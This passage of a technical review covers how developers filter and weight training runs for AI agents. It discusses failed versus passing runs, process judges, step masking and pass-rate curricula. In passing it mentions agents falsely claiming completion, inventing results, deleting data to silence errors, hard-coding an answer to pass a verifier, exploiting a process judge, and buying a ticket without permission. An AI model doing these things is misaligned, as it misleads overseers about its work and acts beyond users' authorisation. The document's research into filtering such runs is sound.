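Dropping the failures lowered each student's score by 5.6 points. Cutting the data to the same size without singling out failures lowered it by 3.3 points, so more than half of the loss seems to come from having less data. The remaining 2.3 points amount to two benchmark tasks. When the students had three attempts at each task, the gap was three tasks for the smaller student and two for the larger. All four comparisons favour keeping failures, but differences this small could easily arise by chance.

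Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose the smaller set. If they drew it at random, it contained roughly 900 passing runs and 1,400 failures. Matching the two sets in size still leaves a difference in difficulty. Each task has only one run, so the passing set excludes every task the teacher failed, while a random set would include both easy and hard tasks.

Cheng and colleagues then used four language models to judge whether the agent had actually completed the task in each of 300 randomly chosen failed runs. Each model classified between 63.3% and 70.3% of the runs as completed. By majority vote, the figure was 67.7% (95% interval 62.2% to 72.8%).

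If the judges are right, about 2,300 of the 3,400 failures were false negatives, and the filter discarded about as many correct runs as it kept. The full dataset would then be about 81% correct instead of 40%. Most of the runs labeled failures that helped the students would have been successes, so the experiment would be evidence against this verifier rather than against training only on correct runs.

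There is good reason to distrust the tests, because a language model wrote them and the pipeline checked only that they ran without errors and that they failed before the agent had done anything. The pipeline had no reference solution for checking whether a test was too strict. Pi and colleagues did not generate reference solutions for their synthetic tasks either, so their filter may have rejected correct runs.

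The judges may also be unreliable. They read the runs without executing anything, and Hu and Chong found that model judges can be very lenient with coding runs. The four models agreed fairly closely, but they could be making the same mistakes. Cheng and colleagues had people check the judges' work elsewhere in the project but report no such check for these 300 runs.

They instead take the result as a sign that most steps in a failed run are correct and that a few critical steps cause the failure. Both explanations fit the last row of the table, where training made every token of a failed run less likely. That student did worse than the one that never saw the failures, but by only one task. Penalizing a whole run also discourages its good steps, whether the run contains one real mistake or none.

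### The case for keeping only successes

Many developers still admit only correct runs. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an agent that performs statistical tests. Its training set includes only runs that reached the right decision about the hypothesis and whose p-value, if reported, was within a factor of ten of the true one. The filter, which also checks the format, kept 3,851 of 4,611 runs. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 33,000 search runs for correct answers, valid tool results and overall quality. After SFT on these runs, an eight-billion-parameter student scored 24.2% on a Chinese search benchmark, close to the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size whose training included reinforcement learning. This shows that a student can learn to carry out long searches without imitating failures, though it doesn't prove that the filter helped.

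An experiment on robots gives more direct support for the gate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a model both to choose a robot's actions and to predict their results. The robot succeeded more often when the model still learned to predict results from failed attempts but was not trained to copy the actions in them. The data, random seed and training schedule were unchanged. Copying failed attempts may do more harm in robotics than in search because a failed grasp is usually a fault in the movement itself, whereas a failed search can consist mostly of sensible steps.

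In *Beyond Where to Look*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that the filter helped, this time in reinforcement learning on questions about images. They added one attempt by a larger expert model to each group of seven attempts by the student. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Expert attempts | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| All | 57.5% | 57.9% |
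| Correct only | 58.5% | 59.5% |

More than half of the gain from the expert comes from the filter under both algorithms, though the gains are small and reported without error bars. Lu and colleagues reason that a wrong expert attempt adds noise that conflicts with the reward. They also argue that the student's own failures are better negative examples because they show its current mistakes.

GRPO uses failures differently from SFT. A wrong expert attempt usually gets a negative advantage, so without the filter the student learns to avoid the expert's text instead of copying it. The result is closer to the one Cheng and colleagues got from penalising failures. Together, the two experiments suggest that training a student to avoid a stronger model's failed work is a poor use of that work.

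Benchmark accuracy may also miss some of the harm from imitating failures. Li, Jiang and colleagues prompt the teacher to state its confidence in each answer. A student trained on thousands of confident wrong answers could search as well as before but learn to be overconfident, which accuracy does not measure.

In terminal tasks, the equivalent risk is a false claim that the work is finished. Cheng and colleagues examined failures by their largest student, which was trained on both successful and failed runs. One task was to remove layout warnings from a document by swapping words for synonyms on an approved list. The student used words that were not on the list, saw that the warnings were gone and declared the task complete. Models trained only on successes make such mistakes too, so a fair test would compare how often each kind of student makes them.

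The data lost by discarding failed runs is also cheap to replace. Cheng and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the whole pipeline, or 43 cents per passing run. At that price, replacing all 3,400 failures with passing runs on new tasks would cost about $1,500. The new runs would still come mostly from tasks that are easy for the teacher, and that skew is harder to fix than the lost volume.

*FailForge* (2026) returns to tasks that the teacher failed five times in a row. A model turns those failures into general advice, which the teacher uses in five more attempts. Only the first success enters the training set. One baseline is a student whose teacher gets five extra attempts without advice, which separates the effect of the advice from that of more sampling. Developers can also use failed runs to find weak points without training a model to imitate those runs. *Motif 3* (2026) finds error-prone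 decisions in failed runs and trains the student on corrected versions. *RMSWeb* (2026) compares successful and failed runs on the same web task, then concentrates reinforcement learning on the steps where they diverge.

A cleaner test of the gate would fix the number of runs and vary only the share of failures. A model card on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, describes this design for a command-line agent. Three sets of 2,040 runs contain 0%, 20% and 38% imperfect runs. A fourth set contains only the 1,255 fully passing runs from the 38% set, so comparing the two can test whether adding imperfect runs to the same successes helps. The card reports training losses but no success rates, and warns that the losses cannot be used to judge which agent is better.

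### When a failed run is worth keeping

The downside of a correctness gate depends first on how much data it removes, which varies widely between projects. *ZGCM-1* (2026) falls in the middle of the range. It labels failed terminal runs and keeps them so that developers can choose whether to train on them.

| Dataset | Teacher | Usable runs | Successful runs | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
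| *Fisher-R1* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4,611 | 3,851 | 16% |
| *ZGCM-1* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,653 | 8,488 | 27% |
| *ZGCM-1* | GLM-5.2 | 10,656 | 7,260 | 32% |
| *OpenResearcher* | GPT-OSS-120B | about 97,000 | about 55,000 | 43% |
| *Terminal-World* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5,723 | about 2,300 | 60% |
| Nemotron-Terminal, synthetic tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 264,207 | 83,448 | 68% |

A developer has little to gain from keeping failed runs if the gate removes only a sixth of all runs. If it removes two thirds, the developer should find out why before discarding the failed runs, since a high failure rate can mean that the tasks are hard, the time limit is too short or the tests are wrong.

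The teacher's ability probably matters too. In all three direct tests, the failures came from large, capable models. The students in *Terminal-World* scored below 5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before training, far behind DeepSeek-V3.2. Even a failed run from such a teacher demonstrates skills the student lacks. A model trained on its own failures, as in *STaR* without its filter, has much less to learn from them.

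The evidence on student size is mixed. Yang and colleagues' larger student improved substantially after training only on failed runs, while their smaller one barely improved. But Pi and colleagues' student was just as small and did best on unfiltered data, and the performance of Cheng and colleagues' two students fell by the same amount when failed runs were removed. Small students may cope with failed runs if the training set also includes successful ones, though no one has tested this directly.

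The reason a run failed may be the most useful guide to whether to keep it. A run that failed because of a faulty test belongs in the training set. A long search that narrowly missed the answer can still demonstrate good technique, and an unfinished run may be useful up to the point where the agent began to repeat itself. If a run went wrong at one identifiable decision, the developer can keep the steps before it, or leave the mistake in the context and train only on the repair, as in *CUA-Recovery*. Runs in which the agent invents a result, deletes data to silence an error or falsely reports success are poor examples to imitate, even if their earlier steps were competent.

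## Selecting and rewarding by how the work was done

Developers have to judge how the work was done if they want to keep a failed run for its good steps or drop a passing run from which the model would learn little. They apply that judgment by filtering whole runs, leaving single steps out of the training loss, or changing which steps reinforcement learning strengthens.

One recorded run from *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of 320 everyday professional tasks (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), can illustrate all of these methods. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university paper, take the dimensions of a fish bag from it and calculate the bag's volume. It gave the right answer after six turns, one of which it spent on an irrelevant page.

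A correctness gate would reduce this run to a pass. Wu and colleagues also had a language model score each turn from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether it served the goal ($g$), how efficient it was ($e$), how well it used the available information ($i$) and whether it checked results ($v$). The score for turn $t$ is

$$s_t = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t).$$

| Turn | What the agent did | $g$ | $e$ | $i$ | $v$ | Score |
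|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the paper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2 | Opened a relevant page, took only part of the information | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 4 | Opened the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6 | Checked and gave the answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

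The run's process score is the average over its turns, 0.662. Without turn 3 it would be 0.781. The judge scored checking at 0.5, a default value, on every turn except the last, so the checking scores carry little information about the earlier turns.

### Filtering whole runs

For training data, Wu and colleagues kept runs that reached the right answer and had a process score of at least 0.65. The fish-bag run narrowly passes. With the rest of the run unchanged, a second page as useless as the first would have lowered its score to 0.58 and excluded it.

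To test the filter, they had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 attempt about 20,400 tasks from three existing collections. About 7,200 runs met both conditions. They trained student models on the 5,000 of these with the highest process scores and, for comparison, trained the same models on 5,000 correct runs chosen at random. The table shows average task scores on ClawTrack, which measure completion, safety and recovery from tool errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

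| Student | Before training | Random correct runs | Correct runs with high process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

With the number of runs fixed, selecting them by process roughly tripled the gain in task score from training. Wu and colleagues emphasise how many tasks were passed at least once in three attempts. But passing requires a high process score from the same kind of judge that selected the training data, so the task score is the fairer test.

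The two training sets may still differ in other ways. Process scores fall as tasks get harder, and some teachers score higher than others, so the filter may have changed the mix of tasks and teachers. Some of ClawTrack's test tasks are also adapted from WildClawBench, one of the three collections. If the filter kept more runs from that collection, the students may have improved partly because their training tasks were more like the test tasks, and not only because the work they learned from was better.

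A stricter test would compare runs by one teacher on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek's runs, and students scored less than one point higher when the runs were selected by observation ratio than with random selection. Observation ratio is a much cruder measure of process, but the result suggests that some of the gain on ClawTrack may come from the mix of tasks and teachers.

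The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the average scores of three experts on 50 turns. The experts used the same written criteria as the judge, so the agreement shows that the judge applies the criteria much as a person would. It does not show that the criteria identify work that helps a student.

Judging also takes computation, adding about 21% to the tokens the agent reads during a run. Each task also needs its own criteria, and by Wu and colleagues' figures a model writes about 8,000 tokens to produce them, roughly three times what the agent writes in one run. A benchmark can reuse the criteria over many attempts at a task, but the training pool had only about one run per task.

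#### Separate checks for separate faults

A single average score can hide a serious fault when several other turns are good. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate a web browser and accept a run only if it passes three separate verifiers.

The correctness verifier depends on the website. On live sites, a language model writes criteria for the task and scores the run step by step. The run must score at least 0.8 to pass. On simulated sites, a program lists every change to the site's database, and a language model judges whether those are the changes the user asked for. If the task only asks for information, the verifier compares the agent's answer with a prepared one.

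The efficiency verifier is another language model, which checks each run for loops and unnecessary actions and rates it from 1 to 5. A run needs at least a 4 to enter the training set. The fish-bag run would meet this minimum if the verifier took off one point for the wasted page, but not if it took off two.

The last verifier checks whether the agent consulted the user when it should have. The expected behaviour depends on whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. An agent asked only to book a flight must ask for the missing details and get permission before it pays. If the user has already provided everything and approved the purchase, the agent should finish without asking. A run that buys the right ticket without permission can look correct and efficient, so the other two verifiers could easily miss the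 fault.

Awadallah and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter agent completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, compared with 34.1% for its seven-billion-parameter predecessor. The new agent also had a different base model, teacher and set of training websites, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the filters helped.

They also shaped the process before recording it, by not letting the teacher jump straight to a results page with a complicated web address. A small student would struggle to copy that trick and would miss the practice of using the site.

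#### Behaviour, outcome or both

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, directly compared a process filter with an outcome filter. Each of their agents receives a base language model, a graphics processor and a few hours to train the model to a higher score on a benchmark.

The behaviour filter removes runs that contain known bad practices, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without examining any failures. The outcome filter removes runs whose final model did not improve. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining runs, then tested it on 12 combinations of base model and benchmark. A score of 0 means no improvement over the base model, and 100 means matching the developer's instruction-tuned version.

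| Filter on the training runs | Average score | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 7 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 of 12 |

The agent scored 5.80 before training. Gao and colleagues do not report the size of the two single-filter sets, so this comparison does not control for the amount of data. However, if each set contained every run that passed its filter, the combined set was the smallest, so extra data cannot explain its lead.

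A single combination can move the average by up to 8.3 points, so the difference between the two filters used alone means little. The lead from using both is harder to dismiss, although more than half of the lead over the behaviour filter alone comes from one benchmark, which tests whether functions are called correctly.

The outcome filter kept few attempts at difficult mathematics because they rarely improved the model. Gao and colleagues blame this for the agent's weakness in competition mathematics. That explanation is incomplete, because the agent trained with only the behaviour filter also scored 0 there, even though its training data should have included those attempts.

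Filtering also wastes every run it rejects. When Gao and colleagues warned the teacher about the bad habits, the share of runs that passed the filter rose from 42% to 56% in samples of 100.

#### Ignoring the final verdict

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) went further and selected runs without using their outcomes. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each of 1,535 long command-line tasks twice. A language model then read every run without seeing the test result. It kept a run if the record was intact and free of cheating, the agent responded to what it observed, and the work stayed coherent over many turns. It could keep a failed run if the run showed sound diagnosis or recovery.

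The reviewer kept 2,852 of 3,070 runs, or 93%. On a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher's pass rate was only 50%, so a correctness gate would probably have removed about half of the data.

Training on these runs raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. The *Terminal-Universe* pipeline, which keeps only passing runs, had reached 52.8% from the same starting model with 32,000 runs. But Zou and colleagues used different tasks and much longer runs, averaging 53 turns, so the scores don't show which filter is better. Their filter also removed only 7% of runs, so it probably contributed little. The result mainly shows that a student model can learn a lot from a strong teacher's long runs without selecting them for success.

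A reviewer who does not know the verdict cannot simply repeat it, but may mistake wrong work that reads well for correct work. The judge that Hu and Chong tested recognised almost none of the failed coding runs as failures.

### Leaving bad steps out of the loss

A whole-run filter has to accept turn 3 of the fish-bag run or give up the other five turns. Masking the loss on single steps, as Yang and colleagues did with observation commands, allows a finer choice. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, apply this to software agents by reducing

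$$-\sum_{t} w_t \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j}),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token the agent wrote in that step, and $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. With $w_3 = 0$, the student would read the irrelevant page and learn to open a better source afterwards, but would not learn to open the irrelevant page.

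JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* mentions other ways to remove a mistake: cutting the run off at the first one or deleting the mistake from the record. Cutting the run off loses any recovery that follows, and deleting the mistake leaves a sequence of events that never happened.

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs from the SWE-smith data. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps without showing it how each run ended. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different combinations of the data and tested each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

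| Training data | Runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 5,000 | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| Passing runs | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Passing and failed runs | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Passing runs, plus failed runs masked | 10,000 | 32.2% |
| Passing and failed runs, both masked | 10,000 | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone produced most of the gain, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a strong teacher's failures have some training value. But adding the failed runs to the passing ones lowered the score by 2.4 points, whereas keeping failures did no measurable harm in the three direct tests described earlier.

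Two of the comparisons hold the runs fixed and change only the masking. Masking added 1.1 points with failed runs alone (95% interval 0.4 to 1.8) and 3.7 points with the mixed set. The headline result, 32.2% against 30.9% for passing runs alone, compares training on 10,000 runs with training on 5,000. That 1.3-point gap is also only slightly larger than the average change of 1.1 points from retraining with a different random seed. Both models solved 45.8% of the tasks at least once in seven attempts, so the extra data seems to have made the agent more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could solve.

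The labels were poor. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Masking the flagged steps in failed runs still brought gains, so even a weak judge can help. Masking them in passing runs too lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although this removed only about 4% of the steps in those runs. Mistakes are presumably rarer in passing runs, so a larger share of the flags there were probably false.

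The judge's instructions also favor a particular style of work. The judge has to imagine the shortest correct path and label as harmful any step that moves away from it, including work on irrelevant files. It would therefore label turn 3 of the fish-bag run as harmful, but it could also do so for the exploratory reading that helped Yang and colleagues' students. A developer who wants a student to explore before acting needs different instructions.

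Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660, or about 13 cents a run. That is cheap compared with generating the runs, but a developer also needs people to take the time to check the quality of the labels.

#### Masking errors without a judge

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains small agents to analyse satellite data by writing Python code. It uses only runs that end in the right answer, but many of these contain errors and repairs. It sets $w_t$ to 0 whenever the environment reports that the code crashed or the agent broke a rule of the interface.

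Training on runs from 12 tasks raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 176 other tasks from 31.8% to 41.5%, and an eight-billion-parameter model's from 19.3% to 46.6%. These gains come from the whole fine-tuning stage, including the choice of runs, so it is unclear how much masking contributed.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) attributes a gain of more than two points to masking alone. It finds mistakes in coding runs by searching the terminal output for error messages, except those that come from running tests or reproducing a bug. This exception is necessary because running the broken script in the refunds task produces an error message but is a sensible first move that the student should learn. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks only turns with badly formatted commands.

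Such rules are very easy to apply and do not depend on a judge's taste, but they miss a great deal. In turn 3 of the fish-bag run, the website returned an irrelevant page without an error message, so the turn would stay in the loss.

#### Whether the agent could have known

A step can be correct, efficient and free of errors but still be a bad example if the teacher knew something the student won't. Suppose a developer gave the teacher a hint containing the address of the right paper, then removed the hint from the training example. Turn 4 would look excellent, but a student trained on it would learn to make up web addresses.

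*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which covers customer-service and other tool-use tasks, trains the student on a tool call only if the call ran without error and any identifier in it, such as an order number, had already appeared in something the agent could see. Rejected calls stay in the context. The whole run must also succeed, so this filter supplements a correctness gate.

Qwen3-8B averaged 68.0% over three benchmarks with the rule and 65.2% with a looser selection of steps from successful runs. Hu, Wen and colleagues matched the rest of the procedure as closely as they could, but each result comes from a single run, and one task on one of the benchmarks is worth more than half a point.

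Giving every conversation equal weight, which has nothing to do with the quality of the steps, had a larger effect. A long conversation normally counts for more than a short one because it can turn into several training examples. When Hu, Wen and colleagues equalized the weights, the average rose from 59.9% to 68.0% with the same runs and masks, although most of that gain came from one benchmark. Masking also changes how much each run contributes to the loss, so researchers who don't control for this may mistake an effect of the weighting for an effect of the choice of steps.

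The evidence for process selection also comes largely from one family of models. Wu et al., Gao et al., Zou et al., Slinko et al., Ouyang et al. and Hu et al. all trained Qwen students, as did the Fara-1.5 team. How a student model already behaves probably affects which demonstrations help it, so the results may not carry over to other models.

### Rewarding the process in reinforcement learning

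GRPO gives the wasted page in the fish-bag run as much credit as the search that led to the paper. A developer could add a process judge's score to the reward, but the model might learn to exploit the judge, as happened in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Several methods therefore rely on evidence that a program can collect.

#### Choosing among correct rollouts

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, keep correctness as the reward and change which rollouts the model learns from. Their agent solves mathematics problems with the help of Python, and even its correct solutions often contain code that crashed. The method has three steps:

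1. Sample twice as many rollouts as the update needs.
2. Keep a random half of the failures, so that the model still learns from a variety of mistakes.
3. Keep half of the successes, favouring those with fewer tool errors and cleaner formatting.

If six of 16 rollouts pass, the update uses three passes, probably the cleanest ones, and five failures. GRPO then calculates advantages in the usual way. A correct solution with several crashes is less likely to be included in the update, but it is never penalized for the crashes, so the model has little reason to avoid ambitious code that might fail at first.

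The 14-billion-parameter agent reached 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.8% on AIME 2025 after 510 training steps. Those scores reflect the whole training recipe, not the resampling alone. Resampling requires twice as many rollouts per update, and it can detect only the problems that the tools report. The fish-bag run had no tool errors, so it would rank among the cleanest.

#### Putting the process into the reward

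Ouyang and colleagues put the process into the reward itself when they trained their satellite-data agents further. A correct run with $T$ turns and $E$ errors earns

$$10 - 0.1\,T - 0.25\,E.$$

A failed run starts at -1 and gains up to 1.45 for finding the right categories of tool, reading the right documentation and completing the right data-processing steps, as judged against a reference solution. The best possible failure therefore scores 0.45, which is still below the reward for success. Because failed runs can receive different rewards, GRPO can favour the attempts that got furthest even when all of them fail.

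The penalty for extra turns can have a large effect even when rewards barely differ. Suppose the model makes 12 attempts at the fish-bag task, the group size Ouyang and colleagues use, and all are correct. Eleven take five turns, and one takes six because of the irrelevant page. The rewards are 9.5 and 9.4, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only about 0.028 here, so the longer run gets an advantage of -3.32. A correctness-only reward would have produced no update, but with the penalty, training strongly discourages the whole run, including the search that found the paper.

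A small preference for short runs thus becomes a strong one whenever the attempts differ only in length. This may be useful if the extra turns are unnecessary, but it is risky if the agent uses them to check its work. Singh and colleagues' search agent, for instance, became more accurate with a reward for tool calls that also made its responses much longer.

Ouyang and colleagues add a rule that limits part of the damage. If a correct run has a negative advantage, they set the advantage to 0 for the turns after the last error, so that training does not discourage the recovery. If a correct run has a positive advantage, they set it to 0 for the turns with errors, so that training does not encourage those turns. The rule would have protected turns 4 to 6 of the fish-bag run if turn 3 had returned an error message, but turn 3 returned a page, so the rule protects none of them.

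Reinforcement learning raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.5% to 65.9% and the eight-billion-parameter model's from 46.6% to 61.4%. These large gains include the effect of ordinary training with a reward for correct answers. The progress scores also require a detailed reference solution for every task, which is easier to obtain for a fixed set of tools than for open-ended work.

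#### Testing whether a step mattered

A developer can also measure a step's effect directly. A method called ProVer takes a segment of a run that may have decided the outcome and samples continuations from just before it and just after it. If $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the shares of those continuations that pass, the effect of the segment is

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}.$$

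Suppose an agent in the refunds task deletes the refund that Python cannot read. If six of eight continuations from before the deletion pass and none of the eight from after it do, $\Delta$ is -0.75, which clearly identifies the deletion as the mistake without anyone having to define good work.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If the irrelevant page in the fish-bag run lowered the chance of success from 75% to 65%, eight continuations on each side would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.23, more than twice the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 166 continuations on each side. Testing every step this way would take far too much compute, so it makes sense to test only the segments that look decisive. That requires a way to pick those segments, and a poor choice wastes the samples.

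The method also treats the wasted page as harmless if the agent always recovers from it. That is right for accuracy, but a developer who cares about cost would still want to discourage wasted pages.

The test also depends on the verifier that judges the continuations. Suppose an agent hard-codes the refunds total, and two of eight continuations started before that step pass, while all eight started after it pass. The estimated effect is +0.75, so the method would identify the hard-coded answer as the best step in the run.

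## Choosing tasks by pass rate

In reinforcement learning, developers usually choose tasks by pass rate, preferring those the model solves some of the time.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty carry the most signal

GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both a pass and a failure. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

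$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt passes and the chance that every attempt fails. The table gives the result for groups of eight, along with the variance of the reward.

| Pass rate | Reward variance, $p(1-p)$ | Chance of both outcomes in eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 33.7% |

A task at either extreme therefore wastes about two thirds of its groups. The variance matters because it affects how quickly training can raise the pass rate. The direction of fastest improvement on a task is

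$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{pass}}$ is the average change to the model that would make a passing attempt more likely, and $\bar g_{\text{fail}}$ is the same for a failing attempt. The first factor is the variance, which is about five times as large at 0.5 as at 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces that ratio to a little over two. The second factor measures how much passes differ from failures, and the pass rate contains no information about it.

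Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a more formal argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the starting model with the best model that training could reach under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. They state that the KL divergence between the two is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, a bound that is largest when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5.

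This is an approximation for large $\beta$, not a strict bound. At $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the exact formula gives 0.120, slightly below the stated minimum of 0.125. The ranking of tasks also changes when the penalty is weaker. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact distance is 6.5 for a pass rate of 0.05, 4.3 for 0.5 and 0.4 for 0.95, so hard tasks can leave the model the most to learn. The better argument for tasks with middling pass rates is that they produce a usable signal from fewer rollouts.

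### Replacing uniform groups

The simplest design throws away groups with identical verdicts and samples replacements. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. Each training step has three parts:

1. Sample 16 answers to each problem in a batch and check them.
2. Discard every problem whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. Draw more problems until the batch is full, then update the model.

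Without replacements, the useful part of each batch shrinks as the model masters more problems, and the updates become noisier. Five changes to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling, added last, brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, although the changes were tested in only one order. The extra sampling barely affected the total training time, because each step already had to wait for the longest answers and the model needed fewer steps.

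Dynamic sampling does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. DAPO performed best with dynamic sampling switched off. The technique may help only when many groups would otherwise contain answers with identical rewards.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a fixed group size discards most hard tasks, including those the model can occasionally solve. At a pass rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight rollouts and 96% with 64. It therefore varies the number of rollouts by task. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems.

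### Keeping a band of pass rates

Dynamic sampling still keeps a problem that the model solved only once in 16 attempts. Bae and colleagues accept a problem only if its pass rate falls between two limits, such as 0.25 and 0.75 (4 to 12 passes out of 16). They replace rejected problems until the batch is full. Because the current model makes the attempts, a problem can enter this range as the model improves and leave it later.

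They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with different limits and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| All except those with no passes | 24.9% |
| All except those with no failures | 24.2% |
| Those with at least one pass and one failure | 27.3% |
| Pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4% |
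| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |

The best pass-rate band gained nearly four points over plain sampling. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%.

The second and third rows are puzzling. A group with no passes provides no signal about correctness, so replacing it should not hurt, yet accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Chance may explain a difference of that size. The training also included rewards for format and language, which can vary even within a group of wrong answers. The gradual rise in accuracy from wide bands to narrower ones is more convincing than any single comparison.

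With a narrow band of pass rates, from 0.4 to 0.6, the model exceeded plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates, but it needed many more rollouts to fill each batch, which can lengthen training overall. Measuring pass rates once before training avoids the extra rollouts, but the estimates go out of date. The four versions that did this scored between 26.3% and 28.4%.

### Returning to the hardest problems

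In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a model for competitive programming by concentrating on the problems it solves least often. They found that in an ordinary training run on 175 problems, the model improved fastest on those where its initial accuracy was moderate, as the theory predicts. It barely improved on the hardest, which could limit what it ever learns to do.

They therefore trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two stages after SFT. The first stage used about 9,000 problems of varied difficulty, with eight rollouts each, to make the model's answers more varied and less repetitive. The second stage used the hardest 72 of the 175 problems, then the hardest 50, then the hardest 25, with at least 64 rollouts per problem. The table shows success on recent contests with 32 and 33 problems.

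| Reinforcement learning after SFT | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| The 9,000 problems only | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| All 175 problems only | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| The hardest of the 175 only | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Both stages | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 67.8% | 18.8% |

Both stages together did better than either alone, and extra hard problems helped a little more. Zhu, Cai and colleagues blame easy problems for the collapse in the third row. But that run also had a shorter answer-length limit than the run on the hardest problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

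These results conflict less than they might seem to with the case for a band of pass rates, because the useful range of difficulty depends on how many rollouts a developer can run per problem. A problem with a 5% pass rate is a poor choice with eight rollouts but a reasonable one with 64.

Training in stages does not guarantee a gain. When Pi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, their student model scored 10.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the data split into two stages and 13.0% with the data mixed.

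### Curricula for agents that take many steps

Agent runs are long, so estimating each pass rate takes a lot of compute. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes training for agents that operate desktop applications. The model attempted 172 tasks eight times each, and only 74 had pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9. With eight attempts, any task with mixed results has a pass rate from 0.125 to 0.875, so this band removes only the tasks that the model always passed or always failed.

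The remaining tasks still gave a weak signal, because one verdict covered up to 50 steps. Some behaviours, especially successful calls to the harder tools, never appeared in any rollout and so could not be rewarded. Choosing different tasks can fix this only if the model sometimes shows the missing behaviour on them.

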